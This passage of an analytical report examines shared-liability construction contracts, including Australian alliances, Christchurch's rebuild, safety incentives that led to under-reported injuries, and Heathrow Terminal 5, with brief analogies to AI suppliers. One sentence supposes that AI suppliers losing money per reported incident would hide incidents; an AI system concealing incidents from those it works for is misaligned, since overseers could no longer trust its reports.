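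The waiver may matter most for whether firms admit their own mistakes, but none of the studies' 31 measures recorded who had reported whose mistake. A ventilation contractor that sees the structural drawings early can spot a clash with a steel beam whether or not it is allowed to sue the engineer. It may be slower to admit that its own drawing is wrong if others can sue it.

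## Australian public works: alliances and what they cost

Australian alliance contracts usually waive more of the claims between the parties than American IPD contracts do. Australian governments have used them for roads, railways and water works worth tens of billions of dollars. Most of the evidence on alliances is about cost, and much less is about defects.

### Why governments chose alliances

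Australia's first alliance developed the Wandoo oil field in 1994. The field's owner wanted to cut costs, share the risks of overruns and delays, and use fewer of its own managers. Public agencies then adopted alliances too, especially during the construction boom of the 2000s. The Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance's *In Pursuit of Additional Value* (2009), a study for the treasuries of four states, puts alliances at about a third of the value of public infrastructure projects. Its detailed figures give 29 per cent, or A$32 billion of road, rail and water alliances in those states from 2004 to 2009 out of A$110 billion spent on such works nationwide.

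Official guidelines recommended alliances for projects with complex or unpredictable risks, tight deadlines, or plans that were likely to change. Agencies also chose alliances to start building months earlier. The firms joined before the design was complete and often began work before agreeing on a price.

Alliances also attracted contractors. Yearly spending on infrastructure had grown from A$12 billion to A$32 billion in five years, so good firms could choose their work. Many told agencies that they would take part only in an alliance that did not select firms on price. They liked the limit on their losses, the more secure profit and the quick selection. The study suggests that agencies may have been competing harder for contractors than contractors were for work. In comments to Victorian officials, one specialist who helped set up alliances said they had never advised a client against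 using one. Private companies had pioneered alliances but did not use them more during the boom, and the study could not explain why.

### What the four treasuries found

The treasuries hired the consultancy Evans & Peck and the University of Melbourne. Their researchers approached the leaders of 71 alliances, each worth more than A$100 million, and received 82 responses covering 46 of them. They then examined 14 alliances closely through documents and interviews. Nine of the 14 were in Queensland, and only two had chosen their firms partly on price. Evans & Peck had advised some of the alliances it was studying, so it arranged several internal reviews of the findings.

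The final cost was on average 45 to 55 per cent above the estimate in the business case, the document a government uses to decide whether to fund a project. The table applies the study's averages, using the midpoint of each range, to a project with a business case estimate of A$200 million.

| Stage | Average change from the stage before | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | | A$200m |
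| Target cost agreed with the firms | +35 to 45% | A$280m |
| Target after changes during the work | +5 to 10% | A$301m |
| Final cost | −0.5% | A$299.5m |

About four-fifths of the cost increase came before the parties had agreed on a target. This project came in slightly under the adjusted target, which left the partners a small saving to share, but it cost the public one and a half times what the government had expected in the business case.

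For comparison, the study cites earlier research that found costs rose from the business case estimate by about 20 per cent under traditional contracts and by 5 to 10 per cent under public-private partnerships. In these partnerships, a private consortium typically finances and builds a project and recovers its money over many years.

### Did the firms inflate their targets?

As on BP's Andrew field, the firms stood to gain from a high target, and they did much of the estimating. The contractors and designers usually supplied the managers who developed the target, and some agencies had too few experienced people to challenge them. The agencies and firms often negotiated as if they were already partners acting in good faith, sometimes with the same lawyer advising both, although their interests were still opposed.

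An independent estimator was supposed to confirm that the target cost was fair. But the estimator often reported to the alliance as a whole instead of the owner, and had a small budget. Some checked only the rates for labour and materials, not whether all the work was necessary.

The two alliances that had used price competition give a rough idea of how much this mattered. In each, two teams prepared rival targets, which came out about 5 to 10 per cent lower than in the other alliances, with lower overheads, design costs and profit margins. On a target of A$280 million, that is a difference of A$14 million to A$28 million, well short of the A$80 million increase in the example. But two projects are a very small sample, and the comparison covered only costs that were easy to compare, so it could have missed padding elsewhere, such as in the allowance for risk.

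The main rival explanation is that the cost estimates in the business cases were too low. Many business cases had no reliable budget or timetable. If the business case for a road leaves out a bridge that designers later find necessary, the target cost will be higher even if every firm is honest. Agencies also tended to use alliances for projects whose risks were hard to estimate in advance, so comparing alliances directly with traditional contracts is unfair. Rising prices during the boom may have added to the gap.

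Poor early estimates probably explain more of the increase than padding does. But they also make padding easier to hide, because an owner without a sound business case has little to check the firms' figures against. Relying on judgement rather than measurement, the researchers thought that better business cases, price competition and their other recommendations could together reduce final costs by 5 to 15 per cent.

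The study also found it suspicious that final costs came within about 2 per cent of the adjusted targets. It called this "statistically improbable" because estimates made before construction typically miss by up to 10 to 20 per cent. It suggested that teams might have adjusted targets towards the costs they expected, or failed to keep early savings. Teams may also have spent savings on extra work so that a large saving would not make the target look too generous. The study could not determine which had happened.

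If the targets did move towards the costs, the firms seldom had a loss to share. Suppose a project's cost rises by A$20 million and its contract splits overruns equally. If the target stays the same, the firms lose A$10 million. If the parties agree that the extra cost came from a change in the owner's requirements, they raise the target by A$20 million, and the owner pays the whole increase. These 14 alliances are therefore weak evidence of how firms behave when pooled liability costs them money.

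A deployer that shared losses with its AI suppliers against an agreed forecast would have a similar problem. The model and tool providers would probably know more than the deployer about how often their agents fail, and they would benefit from a high forecast.

### No disputes outside the alliance

The researchers found no sign that any of the 14 alliances had a dispute between the owner and the firms that it could not settle internally. The no-blame clauses were generally unconditional, although elsewhere the researchers mention agreements that heavily modified the clause or left it out. Most contracts also had no procedure for taking a disagreement beyond the alliance's leadership team.

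This is an advantage over traditional contracts, which sometimes lead to lawsuits. But as with the American hospitals, a lack of claims under a waiver is weak evidence that the work had few defects. These firms had also lost almost no money, so they had little reason to sue.

Unconditional waivers also caused trouble with insurance. Many policies pay only if the insured firm is liable to somebody, and partners who have waived their claims are not liable to one another. The Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance says this is a particular problem for professional indemnity insurance, which covers mistakes such as a faulty design. Some alliances bought special policies for the project. Others made the waiver conditional, as the American standard form C191 does, so that partners could still bring claims an insurer would pay.

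According to the study, these exceptions are complex and uncertain. Few alliances had made a claim, so nobody knew how well either solution would work. Meanwhile, governments had paid an estimated A$300 million to A$600 million in premiums over five years.

### High marks from the participants

The survey asked participants to score their alliance on a scale from "poor" to "game breaking". The owners' representatives generally rated quality, safety and every other area except price as above expectations or better. Both they and the firms believed their own alliances had achieved outstanding results. The researchers looked for a "paradigm shift" or something that had "not been done before", and found little evidence of either.

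Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A road can be excellent without being novel, and the researchers used a very strict standard. But the participants also had reasons to score generously, because they sat on the teams whose work they were scoring. Their contracts generally required a commitment to outstanding results and paid the firms extra for achieving them. Most of the owners' representatives had moved from their agencies into the alliance and shared responsibility for its results, so they were less neutral than they might seem.

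Participants may also value an achievement more than the public does. In an example from the study, a business case allows roadworks to delay drivers by up to 15 minutes, and the alliance reduces the delay to two minutes. The team might well call that game breaking, but whether it is depends on what it costs and what else the government could have done with the money.

Even accurate scores would be weak evidence for pooled liability, because nobody scored similar projects under traditional contracts for comparison. Like the American studies, the ratings don't show who reported whose mistakes. A high teamwork score could therefore come from a team whose members report mistakes freely or from one whose members avoid embarrassing each other.

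The anti-corruption commission in New South Wales had warned in 2006 that partners in an alliance could become too close. An agency might come to depend on its contractors for information and advice, and so fail to consider the public interest. Such an agency might rate its alliance as excellent.

### Later surveys of 61 alliances

Walker, Harley and Mills (2015), in *Performance of Project Alliancing in Australasia*, give a more favourable picture. In 2008, 2010 and 2012, they interviewed the managers of 61 recently completed alliances, two of them in New Zealand. The final cost averaged 4.07 per cent below the last approved target, with a range from 34 per cent below to 31 per cent above.

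This spread is much wider than in the treasuries' 14 cases, so the close match there may have been partly due to the small sample. Some alliances therefore probably did have substantial losses to share. Those that finished above their targets were 8.4 per cent over on average.

Walker and colleagues found no evidence that the targets had been too generous, because each alliance had prepared its budget in the usual way. This is not very reassuring, since the treasuries' researchers had criticised the usual way. Five projects finished more than 15 per cent below target, mainly because the scope of work changed. Walker and colleagues accept that this could reflect either an inflated first estimate or a team that came to understand the job better.

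They found most of the managers through the alliance industry's own association and describe the results as indicative, not conclusive. Their comparison also starts from the approved target, so it leaves out the stage where the treasuries' researchers found most of the increase.

### Bringing back competition

The treasuries' researchers recommended keeping alliances for complex projects with risks that nobody could measure early on. Agencies would have to prepare a proper business case and then choose firms partly on price, unless they could justify an exception. The independent estimator would become the owner's adviser, prepare a separate estimate and question the design as well as the rates. The researchers also wanted a standard national contract with clearer definitions of terms such as "no blame".

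Contractors and many official guidelines had argued that competing on price would damage trust, because a firm that cut its price to win might leave too little money for risks and then argue about every change. The researchers found no sign of this in the two competitive alliances, whose owners reported relationships as good as elsewhere. Although the owners paid both teams, they saved about 2 per cent of the target by having two rival targets prepared rather than one without competition. The drawback was that competition placed heavy demands on the owners' managers.

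It is less clear whether selection without price competition found trustworthy partners. Agencies ran workshops to judge how cooperative each team was, but firms hired coaches and rehearsed beforehand. Some owners complained that the people who had impressed them were unavailable for the project or soon left it.

According to Walker and colleagues, changes in federal and state policy then reduced the number of alliances. They describe a no-blame clause that still allowed the parties to sue for illegality or gross negligence.

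### Melbourne's level crossings

Victoria still relies on alliances for one of its largest programmes, which replaces Melbourne's level crossings with bridges and tunnels. In 2017 the state set up four alliances after they competed for their first packages of sites, and it planned to award them later packages without full price competition. The auditor-general warned that year that firms might bid low for the first packages to gain an advantage in winning later ones. In 2018 the state expanded the programme from 50 sites to 75, and the following year it divided all the remaining sites among the existing alliances, which reduced competition further.

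The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Follow up of Managing the Level Crossing Removal Program* (2020) describes the controls that replaced competition. The state calculates a benchmark for each new package from a database of earlier projects' costs. An alliance can earn a larger performance payment by proposing a target below the benchmark. An independent estimator then checks the proposal against separate data. If the state is still not satisfied, it can give the site to another alliance, as it did in the suburb of Reservoir when the first alliance could not produce a competitive target.

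These controls give the state a benchmark for checking targets, which many owners in earlier alliances lacked. But if earlier crossings cost too much, a benchmark based on them will make inflated targets look reasonable.

Less competition also made it easier for the alliances to share what they knew. Contractors normally protect a good design because it may help them win the next job. Once the state had allocated the sites, the alliances had less to lose by sharing their designs. The state also pays an alliance for adopting another's solution, such as a station design, and runs a joint committee with 13 subcommittees where the alliances exchange lessons. This rewards firms for sharing, whereas a no-blame clause only makes sharing safer.

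The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that the benchmark was working as intended, and the state expected to finish all 75 sites within the A$14.8 billion budget. But by June 2020 the state had released A$1.28 billion from its risk reserve to cover rising costs, leaving A$879 million. It had also added 25 sites, costing A$6.8 billion, without a full business case. The only completed outside review of results covered ten early sites, none of which the new alliances had built from start to finish, so the auditor had no full comparison between the alliances and the earlier contracts.

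More recent figures, such as those in the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Major Projects Performance Reporting 2025* (2026), still come largely from the agencies running the projects, and the auditor did not verify the data. It is harder to exaggerate performance against a budget than a score for teamwork, but an agency can still choose which estimate to measure itself against.

### Auckland's City Rail Link

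The City Rail Link is a 3.45-kilometre underground railway beneath central Auckland and New Zealand's most expensive transport project. The public company responsible for it formed the Link Alliance with six engineering and construction firms to build the tunnels and stations. In 2017 the government and Auckland's council agreed to provide NZ$3.4 billion. They raised this to NZ$4.42 billion in 2019 to pay for longer platforms, higher construction costs and a larger reserve, knowing there was still a 50 per cent chance that the project would cost more.

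B2B News' *The numbers keep getting worse* puts the expected final cost at NZ$5.5 billion and reports that the government has written down its investment by NZ$700 million. The pandemic caused part of the increase, so the alliance cannot be blamed for all of it.

*Governance of the City Rail Link project* (2022), an audit by the Office of the Auditor-General for New Zealand's parliament, reports that the Link Alliance had claimed extra pandemic costs. The project company thought the claim could be significant but could not yet estimate it. The auditor observes that alliances do not always make costs certain and can lead to long negotiations over how to share them when things go wrong. Even when no one is blamed, the parties still have to decide which extra costs they will share and which the owner will bear alone.

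The company also issued two formal improvement notices to the alliance, in 2020 and 2021. The alliance then reorganised its management and gave its board more reliable data. People involved told the auditor that the notices had helped the two sides work together more productively. An owner can apparently criticise its partners formally without ruining the relationship, although this evidence again comes from participants.

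The Office of the Auditor-General did not examine how the alliance's board ran the work, because the alliance is not a public body. It also did not examine whether the project was value for money or whether the company had designed and built its part properly.

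## Christchurch and Victoria: paying construction partners for safety

Safety is a harder test of shared-risk contracts than cost. A cost overrun eventually shows up in a project's accounts, but a strained back or a dropped spanner may enter the records only if somebody on site reports it. Partners with money at stake might prevent more accidents or simply report fewer, and the recorded injury rate would fall either way.

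### Five teams in Christchurch

Earthquakes in September 2010 and February 2011 wrecked many of Christchurch's roads and underground pipes. To repair them, the city council, New Zealand's transport agency and the government's earthquake recovery authority formed an alliance with five construction companies, called the Stronger Christchurch Infrastructure Rebuild Team (SCIRT). SCIRT says the work cost NZ$2.2 billion and included more than 600 projects. McBeth, in *Councillors rue govt funding pullback in SCIRT programme*, gives a figure of about 740 projects and reports that councillors praised SCIRT for completing them within budget.

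Each company had its own delivery team, but all five shared one pool of gains and losses. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Effectiveness and efficiency of arrangements to repair pipes and roads in Christchurch*, a follow-up audit from 2016, explains how the pool would be divided. At the end of the programme, the partners would add up the savings and overruns on every project. The public bodies would take half of the total. The companies would take the other half, adjust it for their joint performance and divide it in proportion to the target cost of the work each had done.

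The teams also competed for projects. SCIRT scored each team on value (35 per cent), customer satisfaction (30 per cent), teamwork (20 per cent) and the environment (15 per cent). It combined this score with measures of time and cost to set the team's target share of the work. Safety had a weight of zero in the score, and SCIRT considered it separately as a possible reason not to give a team a particular project.

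A team therefore could not make up for dangerous sites with low prices. But it also earned no credit for being safer than required, and because it could lose work over a bad record, it had some reason to keep its recorded injuries low, even by underreporting them.

SCIRT told the auditors that the teams had at first focused on beating one another's scores and so collaborated less. One explanation the auditors heard was that the teams understood the competitive parts of the agreement better than the collaborative parts. But the teams may have understood both and competed because it could earn them more. Suppose a team doing a fifth of the work shows a rival how to save NZ$1 million. It receives NZ$100,000, a fifth of the companies' half of the saving. If it keeps the method to itself, and a better score then wins it an extra NZ$20 million project with a 5 per cent fee, it earns NZ$1 million.

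The Office of the Auditor-General found that the teams were collaborating more by 2016, and credited this to changes in how SCIRT allocated work. With 87 per cent of the repairs complete, the teams also had much less work left to compete for. The same was true in Melbourne once the state had allocated the level crossing sites.

By September 2015, subcontractors outside the pool had done 63 per cent of the work by cost. The delivery teams had to hold them to the same standards, but many of the people in most danger probably worked for companies that gained nothing from the alliance's savings.

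The auditors judged SCIRT mostly favourably on cost, progress and management. They did not inspect construction work or assess individual teams, so the audit is not evidence that sharing money made the sites safer.

### Putting a price on an injury

Alliances in Victoria tied money to safety more directly. The main source on them is the Centre for Construction Work Health and Safety Research's *The Use of Commercial Frameworks to Drive Exceptional Health & Safety Performance* (2016), a study from RMIT University in Melbourne that the Victorian government funded. The researchers interviewed 32 people, 24 of them in Australia, seven in Britain and one in the United States. Nineteen worked for contractors and 13 for owners. At least 29 worked in safety, commercial or project management, so the study contains little from the people who do the dangerous work.

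In some earlier alliances, partners could earn extra money for good safety. A score combining injury counts and preventive activities helped determine their gain share. Owners later dropped the bonus because the law already requires safe sites, but kept the deductions for poor results.

One owner's safety director described a sliding scale of deductions for injuries. The partners lost nothing if an injury kept somebody off work for ten days or less. Each day after that cost them A$20,000, with the deduction reaching A$1 million at 60 days.

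This formula rewards partners for preventing an injury, but also for getting the injured person back to work quickly. If someone who needs 40 days to recover returns after 20 to do light work in the site office, the partners save A$400,000. The director said contractors "cottoned onto that very quickly".

The penalties for the worst accidents were much larger. On one project, a death or permanent disability would have cost the partners half their fee, which came to tens of millions of dollars, and a second would have taken nearly all the rest. Partners who have already lost their fee have little more to lose, and a cap on losses creates the same problem in any alliance. Some recent contracts therefore let partners win back up to half of a deduction by scoring well on preventive measures, so they still have a financial reason to improve safety after an early accident.

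Increasing a penalty may achieve little. When one Australian owner doubled the number of sites in a contract, it also doubled the maximum safety penalty from about A$5 million to A$10 million. The contractor's general manager said this would not change how the company worked, and the owner was offered a lower price if it restored the smaller penalty. If a contractor puts the chance of a serious accident at one in ten, the extra A$5 million adds A$500,000 to its price, which the owner pays whether or not the accident happens. In theory, the larger penalty still gives the contractor more reason to be careful after signing, because it keeps the A$10 million if nobody is hurt. But the manager thought the law and the original A$5 million penalty already gave the company enough reason to be careful.

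### Injuries missing from the records

Owners and contractors both told the researchers that tying money to injury counts had distorted the records. The owner's safety manager on one large project said that project staff would go with an injured worker to the doctor and ask for a certificate allowing some kind of work, which kept the injury from counting as lost time. A contractor's safety manager described "extreme pressure" to manipulate data because of bonuses. Elsewhere in Australia, an owner agreed to pay a safety incentive, then discovered that a lost-time injury had been misclassified as one needing only medical treatment.

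These interviews cannot show how many injuries went unreported, but people on both sides gave accounts that reflect badly on their own projects. Earlier research reviewed by the Centre for Construction Work Health and Safety Research also links payments based on injury counts to under-reporting.

Sharing the money could make under-reporting worse. Under separate contracts, a contractor that hides an injury protects only its own payment, and the other firms lose nothing if they expose it. In an alliance, a deduction reduces every partner's gain share, so a partner that exposes a hidden injury loses money. The RMIT researchers cite a 2012 study that similarly found that group rewards for accident-free periods could encourage workers to under-report. A no-blame clause does not help, because the owner still makes the deduction. AI suppliers that lost money for every incident they reported would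 have the same incentive to hide incidents.

Injury rates are hard to interpret once money depends on them. In a 2002 American study, the Construction Industry Institute, a research body whose members include owners and contractors, found that fast-track projects generally had better safety records than slower ones, although pressure to finish quickly usually makes sites more dangerous. The fast-track projects also used safety incentives three times as often. The institute could not tell whether the incentives had prevented injuries or only changed what people reported.

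Deaths are much harder to hide, but they are too rare to show how safe one project is. Even ordinary accidents are rare on most sites. When London was preparing for the 2012 Olympics, British building sites averaged 0.55 accidents per 100,000 hours of work. At that rate, a site with 100 workers would average about one accident a year, and about a third of such sites would have none in a given year by chance.

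### Counting inspections

Injury counts are lagging indicators, because they measure harm that has already happened. The industry has increasingly added leading indicators, which measure preventive work such as inspections, training sessions and short safety briefings. Scores on these don't depend on people reporting injuries, but they have other weaknesses.

The simplest measures of safety performance reward quantity. One contractor's safety manager pointed out that a company with 50 useless briefings would look better than a company with ten good ones. An alliance general manager recalled a target that sent senior managers on monthly inspections. Some were accountants who stood in the exclusion zones around machines, which added to the danger. On another project, the owner let contractors choose four measures of their own, and one safety manager chose something he "was going to do anyway".

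A 2016 analysis by Lingard and colleagues of records from the Regional Rail Link, a large rail programme in Victoria, raises a more serious doubt. It found that some leading indicators followed injuries instead of predicting them. When the injury rate rose, managers responded with more safety activities. If a contract paid for each inspection, partners might therefore earn the most just after a month with many injuries. This also makes it hard to tell from the data whether inspections work, because the most dangerous periods can have the most inspections.

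One alliance stopped counting its managers' safety walks and instead measured how many of the problems they found got fixed. The new measure is closer to what matters, but a team can still improve its score by recording only problems that are easy to fix.

Since 1996 Hong Kong's government has set aside about 2 per cent of the value of public works contracts for safety items such as training and weekly safety walks. Bidders do not compete on the price of these items, and the government pays for them only after an independent audit. Between 1998 and 2007 the accident rate in Hong Kong's construction industry fell by 76 per cent and the rate of fatal accidents by 47 per cent. The fall in deaths is probably the better guide to how much safer the sites became, because a company can't easily leave a death off its records. Other safety measures probably contributed, and critics call the scheme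 bureaucratic. The scheme suggests that an owner can protect spending on safety without asking firms to share losses.

### What owners and contractors think of alliances

Most of the people in the RMIT study thought alliances and other collaborative contracts created good conditions for safety. Owners' representatives tended to say that working towards a common goal improved a project's culture, but contractors, especially the largest, said they would manage safety the same way under any contract. One contractor's project manager estimated that 95 to 98 per cent of people on a project did the same daily work whether or not it was an alliance.

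Both groups have reasons to see it this way. A large contractor bids for every kind of contract and is unlikely to admit being less careful on some of them. An owner that chose an alliance wants to believe it chose well. Neither group offered injury figures that would settle the question. The American comparison of IPD with other projects found no significant difference in recordable injuries.

The interviews are more informative about spending, because several people described specific differences. One owner's project director said that contractors on fixed-price jobs had employed the smallest safety teams they could get away with. A contractor's project director agreed that firms whose costs were reimbursed spent more on safety. He had built a jetty for a fixed price while other firms on the same site had their costs reimbursed. All the firms kept people out from under overhead work, but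 the reimbursed firms also put up screens and railings to catch falling nuts and bolts, even above closed-off areas.

He thought the screens were overkill and suspected that the firms did not care how much they spent. He may have been right, although his own company would have had to pay for any screens it put up. A shared target cost should discourage such spending somewhat, since unnecessary screens would reduce everyone's gain.

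Involving the builder early in design may matter more than either. A contractor's general manager explained that scaffolding and formwork, the temporary moulds for wet concrete, are among the most dangerous parts of a job. A builder who joins early enough can propose precast panels that need neither, but once the design is fixed, the builder can only manage the danger. The RMIT researchers also cite Atkinson and Westall (2010), who found evidence that projects with closer links between design and construction were safer. As with defects in the American hospitals, this benefit does not depend on sharing losses.

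### London 2012 and Crossrail

Nobody died during the 62 million hours of construction work for the London Olympics, a first for the Games. The accident rate was 0.17 per 100,000 hours, which works out to about 105 accidents. At the average rate for British building sites, there would have been about 340.

The owner, a public body called the Olympic Delivery Authority, hired a consortium to manage the programme. The main contractors' contracts reimbursed their costs and shared gains and losses according to time, quality and budget. A contractor that sacrificed safety to achieve those results could lose part of its gain, but the safety manager the researchers interviewed could not remember anyone applying this penalty. The consortium earned money for tasks such as safety monitoring, but not for safety results outside its direct control.

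The authority was a demanding owner. It publicly committed to having no deaths, set one safety standard for every contractor, and required the main contractors to report regularly to its board and adopt a "no blame" culture. It also surveyed workers and managers about safety, collecting almost 10,000 responses from 20 companies between 2008 and 2011. It used the results to find the companies with the best safety cultures, studied what their leaders did, and published the lessons.

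London shows that an owner can run a very safe project without paying for low injury counts. Each main contractor there had its own contract, which is some evidence that firms do not need to pool losses with one another to build safely. But few owners have the same advantages. Companies were proud to work on the Olympics, the public was watching, and the programme lasted long enough for managers to correct early mistakes.

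Crossrail, a £14 billion railway under London, relied more on open comparison. Its managers scored every contractor on safety and shared the results with all of them in a league table. They used site visits as well as statistics, and revised the measures each year in response to recent accidents. For example, after finding that poor communication had contributed to several incidents, they began to check whether small groups of workers were briefed immediately before each task. These practices made the score harder to manipulate than a fixed count of inspections.

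The contracts did not pay directly for safety, but a good position in the table was still worth money because other owners could easily find out which contractors had done well. A contractor on the Olympic site had used its safety record there to help win a later job. On the Andrew oil field, the prospect of future work could matter more to a small firm than its share of the gain. Published results strengthen that incentive because they reach owners who have never worked with the firm. They could also tempt firms to hide accidents, which is a good reason for assessors to visit the sites.

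The researchers were told that the league table worked by the people who ran it. Crossrail also still used money as an incentive, since its own employees received bonuses that depended heavily on safety.

### Very low injury rates in collaborative projects

Supporters of collaborative contracts can point to striking figures that the Construction Industry Institute published in 1996, comparing American partnering projects with ordinary construction. The last column of the table shows how many times better the partnering projects did on each measure.

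| Measure | Partnering projects | Comparison | Times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours without a lost-time accident | 3 million | 48,000 | 62 |
| Safety rating | 5% of the national average | National average | 20 |
| Cases needing a doctor | 74% fewer | Not given | 4 |
| Lost work days | 4 | 6.8 | 1.7 |

If partnering had cut lost-time accidents by a factor of 62, lost work days should have fallen by far more than 41 per cent, unless the remaining accidents were much more serious. More likely, 3 million hours was the best run on one project or a few, while 48,000 was an industry average. Better firms may also have been more likely to choose partnering. The figures are weak evidence that partnering improves safety, and they do not show whether any of the firms shared losses.

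Thames Water's eight2O alliance is a better example because its partners did share gains and losses. The alliance, which included Skanska, Costain and Balfour Beatty, began a five-year programme on London's water system in April 2015. The trade journalist Warburton reports that after 16 months it had 0.08 lost-time injuries per 100,000 hours, less than half the accident rate of the Olympic programme. Injuries on large programmes have often peaked around this stage, but eight2O's did not. At one point it went more than 250 days without an injury that kept anyone off work.

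Thames Water's head of safety attributes this to the contract, but the company also made several other changes. It began choosing partners two years before construction, and psychologists helped interview the managers each company proposed. They also visited the companies' sites and watched the candidates work together for two days. The partners' safety directors then wrote one standard for every project. Warburton quotes only Thames Water and its partners, shortly after the alliance had won an award, and 16 months is less than a third of the programme. The head of safety also said that the Thames Tideway Tunnel, where Thames Water had set safety standards in the same way, was following a similar path. If so, the owner's approach to safety may explain more of eight2O's results than the formula for sharing losses.

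Independent research on safety in alliances is scarce. In Finland, Salomäki, Reiman and Haapasalo (2022), in *On occupational safety management in construction alliance projects*, searched three databases and the references of the papers they found. They found only 14 publications that discussed workers' safety in alliances, although Finland alone had started almost 100 alliance projects in ten years. The publications that mentioned safety as a reason for choosing partners gave little evidence of how owners applied that criterion.

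Salomäki and colleagues also interviewed eight managers from alliances building tram lines in Helsinki and Tampere. One found it easier to discuss safety with everyone, including the owner, than under a traditional contract, which offered only punishments. But a production manager still wanted penalties in the subcontracts so that the alliance could act against unsafe firms. Another interviewee thought the alliance should give more attention to safety when negotiating with subcontractors. Salomäki managed safety for a company that builds light railways, so these findings partly reflect the industry's view of itself.

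### Shared losses, demanding owners and open results

London and eight2O had the lowest reported injury rates. In both, the owner chose its contractors carefully, set a single safety standard and stayed involved, but only eight2O clearly pooled losses among its main firms. The owner's leadership is therefore a more likely cause of the low rates than pooled losses, although two successful programmes described by their own managers are weak evidence for any conclusion.

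Sharing losses may still have helped indirectly. A safety director who had worked under the Olympic contracts called them "absolutely fundamental" but not "the visible driver" of safety. In his view, they allowed contractors to bring the owner bad news and discuss a change without a fight over money. This is plausible, and a no-blame clause has the same purpose. But the Olympic contracts achieved it by requiring early warnings of problems and fair payment for changes, without a general promise not to sue.

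Sharing results openly can help or hurt, depending on what firms compete for. Contractors at Crossrail competed for a reputation, while those in Christchurch competed for the next project in the same programme and at first collaborated less. The Regional Rail Link avoided this problem by making the owner responsible for sharing information, and its safety leader's rule was that nobody owned intellectual property in safety. Safety managers from its separate work packages met every month to discuss accidents and what they had tried, including what had failed. The owner wrote up the lessons and passed them on to later projects.

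The clearest account of people reporting more hazards comes from a British owner's safety director. When he began, his project recorded about as many near misses as incidents. He asked the construction director to judge him by the number of near-miss reports, which he defined loosely as any opportunity for improvement, and he hoped for ten per incident. The project eventually received 90 per incident. Some of the reports were probably trivial, and the ratio would rise if there were fewer incidents or if people hid them. But a worker who reported a loose handrail helped the safety director meet his target, whereas under the Victorian deductions a worker who reported an injury could cost every partner money.

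## Heathrow Terminal 5 and Dudley College: who pays for the shared loss

When partners promise not to sue one another, somebody still has to pay if a loss exceeds the profit they have put at risk. On the Andrew oil field, BP and the other owners would have paid. Two later British projects had different arrangements. At Heathrow Terminal 5, the airport company BAA took nearly all the risk from the start and insured the whole project. Dudley College, a further education college in the English Midlands, bought insurance that would cover cost overruns.

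### The T5 Agreement

BAA began planning its contract in the 1990s, after studying the troubles of other large projects such as the London Underground's Jubilee Line Extension. Building's *We explain how the celebrated T5 agreement works* reports that BAA decided to take legal responsibility for the project's risk itself. Matthew Riley, BAA's commercial director for the terminal, said the possible losses were too large for any private supplier to bear. Ingenia's *Terminal 5* quotes the agreement: "BAA holds all the risk associated with the development."

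BAA paid each supplier's actual costs plus a fixed fee for overheads and profit, according to Global Infrastructure Hub's *Heathrow Terminal 5*. It guaranteed part of the profit and rewarded teams from an incentive fund for exceptional performance. Contractors normally add a margin to their bids for things that may go wrong. BAA had agreed to pay for those things, so it refused to pay for the margin as well. A supplier could miss a bonus but, unlike in a capped alliance, an overrun would not consume its whole fee.

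The Terminal 5 approach runs against the usual policy advice, which Vine (2020) summarises as giving responsibility to whoever can best manage the risk and then holding them to it. Researchers who study innovation in projects argue that this advice works badly when the main risks emerge during the work, and cite Terminal 5 as an example of a better approach.

Riley's example was the terminal's roof. Bad weather in the winter of 2002 put the foundations and lower structure 14 weeks behind. The suppliers put their best people together to recover the time, and handed over to the roof team on the planned day. The head of the steel company Severfield-Rowen said that under a normal contract his firm would have ended up defending itself. Electrical and mechanical contractors, who often compete with one another, also bought cable and other products jointly, saving up to 30 per cent on a couple of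 packages. These accounts come from BAA and its suppliers in the middle of the job, when both had reason to praise the arrangement.

BAA paid for a single insurance policy that covered every supplier. According to Global Infrastructure Hub, the cover included property damage, injury, death and professional indemnity. If each firm has its own insurer, those insurers may argue after an accident about whose customer caused it. A single policy avoids most of that, because an insurer generally cannot sue a firm that its own policy protects. Insurance Times reported that the insurer Zurich also lent BAA's project team two engineers to advise on risk. The insurance did not cover cost overruns, which BAA had to pay itself.

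### On time and on budget

Terminal 5 opened on schedule in March 2008 and within its £4.3 billion budget, according to *Heathrow Terminal 5*, a case study of how BAA managed the cost. De Valence, who writes about the construction industry, credits BAA's handling of risk, its integrated teams and its contract, and says the project had "a remarkable safety record". Without an accident rate, that description doesn't show whether Terminal 5 was safer than a comparable site under another contract.

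The budget result is better supported, and impressive for a project of this size. But BAA set the budget, so the figure has the same weakness as the target on Andrew. BAA had also brought designers and builders into one office from the beginning and chosen many firms it already knew from Gatwick and Stansted. Either step could have saved money even without BAA's promise to carry the risk.

Few owners could make that promise. BAA was a private company, but airlines could not easily leave its airport, and the regulator took BAA's investments into account when setting the charges airlines paid. PocketOS, by comparison, could not have promised to cover Anthropic's and Railway's losses.

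### What went wrong on 27 March 2008

British Airways moved into the terminal on 27 March, and the baggage system failed almost at once. UK Parliament's *Heathrow Terminal 5* (2008), a summary of an inquiry by the House of Commons Transport Committee, reports that problems affected 36,584 passengers on the first day. The airline cancelled more than 500 flights in the first days, according to Travel Weekly's *Terminal 5 opening a ‘national embarassment’, say MPs*. Accounts differ on whether about 23,000 bags missed their flights or had to be sorted by hand.

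The Register's *MPs decry Heathrow T5 fiasco* (2008) quotes the committee's finding that the baggage system contained "no unproven technology", although no other airport had one on this scale. The Dutch company Vanderlande had designed it with IBM technology, and Alstec operated it. FlightGlobal reported that BAA had tested it fully loaded 20 times. But BAA later told MPs that its test bags may have been "too uniform", in which case the tests would have missed problems with the odd shapes and sizes of real passengers' bags.

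Software caused some of the trouble. British Airways told the committee that technicians had installed a filter during testing to keep test messages out of Heathrow's live systems, and that it was still there when the terminal opened. The baggage system therefore received no data about bags transferring from other airlines and sent them to be sorted by hand.

Staff were also unprepared. BAA held the contracts with the computer suppliers, but British Airways had to train its staff to use the systems and to cope if the software failed, as TechCentral.ie's *Software failures key in T5 fiasco, says BA* explains. The airline admitted that this training had not been thorough enough. RTÉ's *BA aware of Terminal 5 problems in advance* adds that staff had difficulty even with parking and getting through security on opening day.

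Training had suffered because parts of the building were late. Travel Weekly quotes a description of the baggage area as "still a building site". The terminal opened on time because British Airways cut the time for testing and for staff to get to know the building. The airline later said it "should not have absorbed the continuing building delays" in this way.

| Fault | Who controlled it | Did the T5 Agreement reach it? |
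|---|---|---|
| Parts of the building finished late | BAA and its suppliers | Yes |
| Test bags unlike passengers' real luggage | BAA | Yes, as part of delivering the baggage system |
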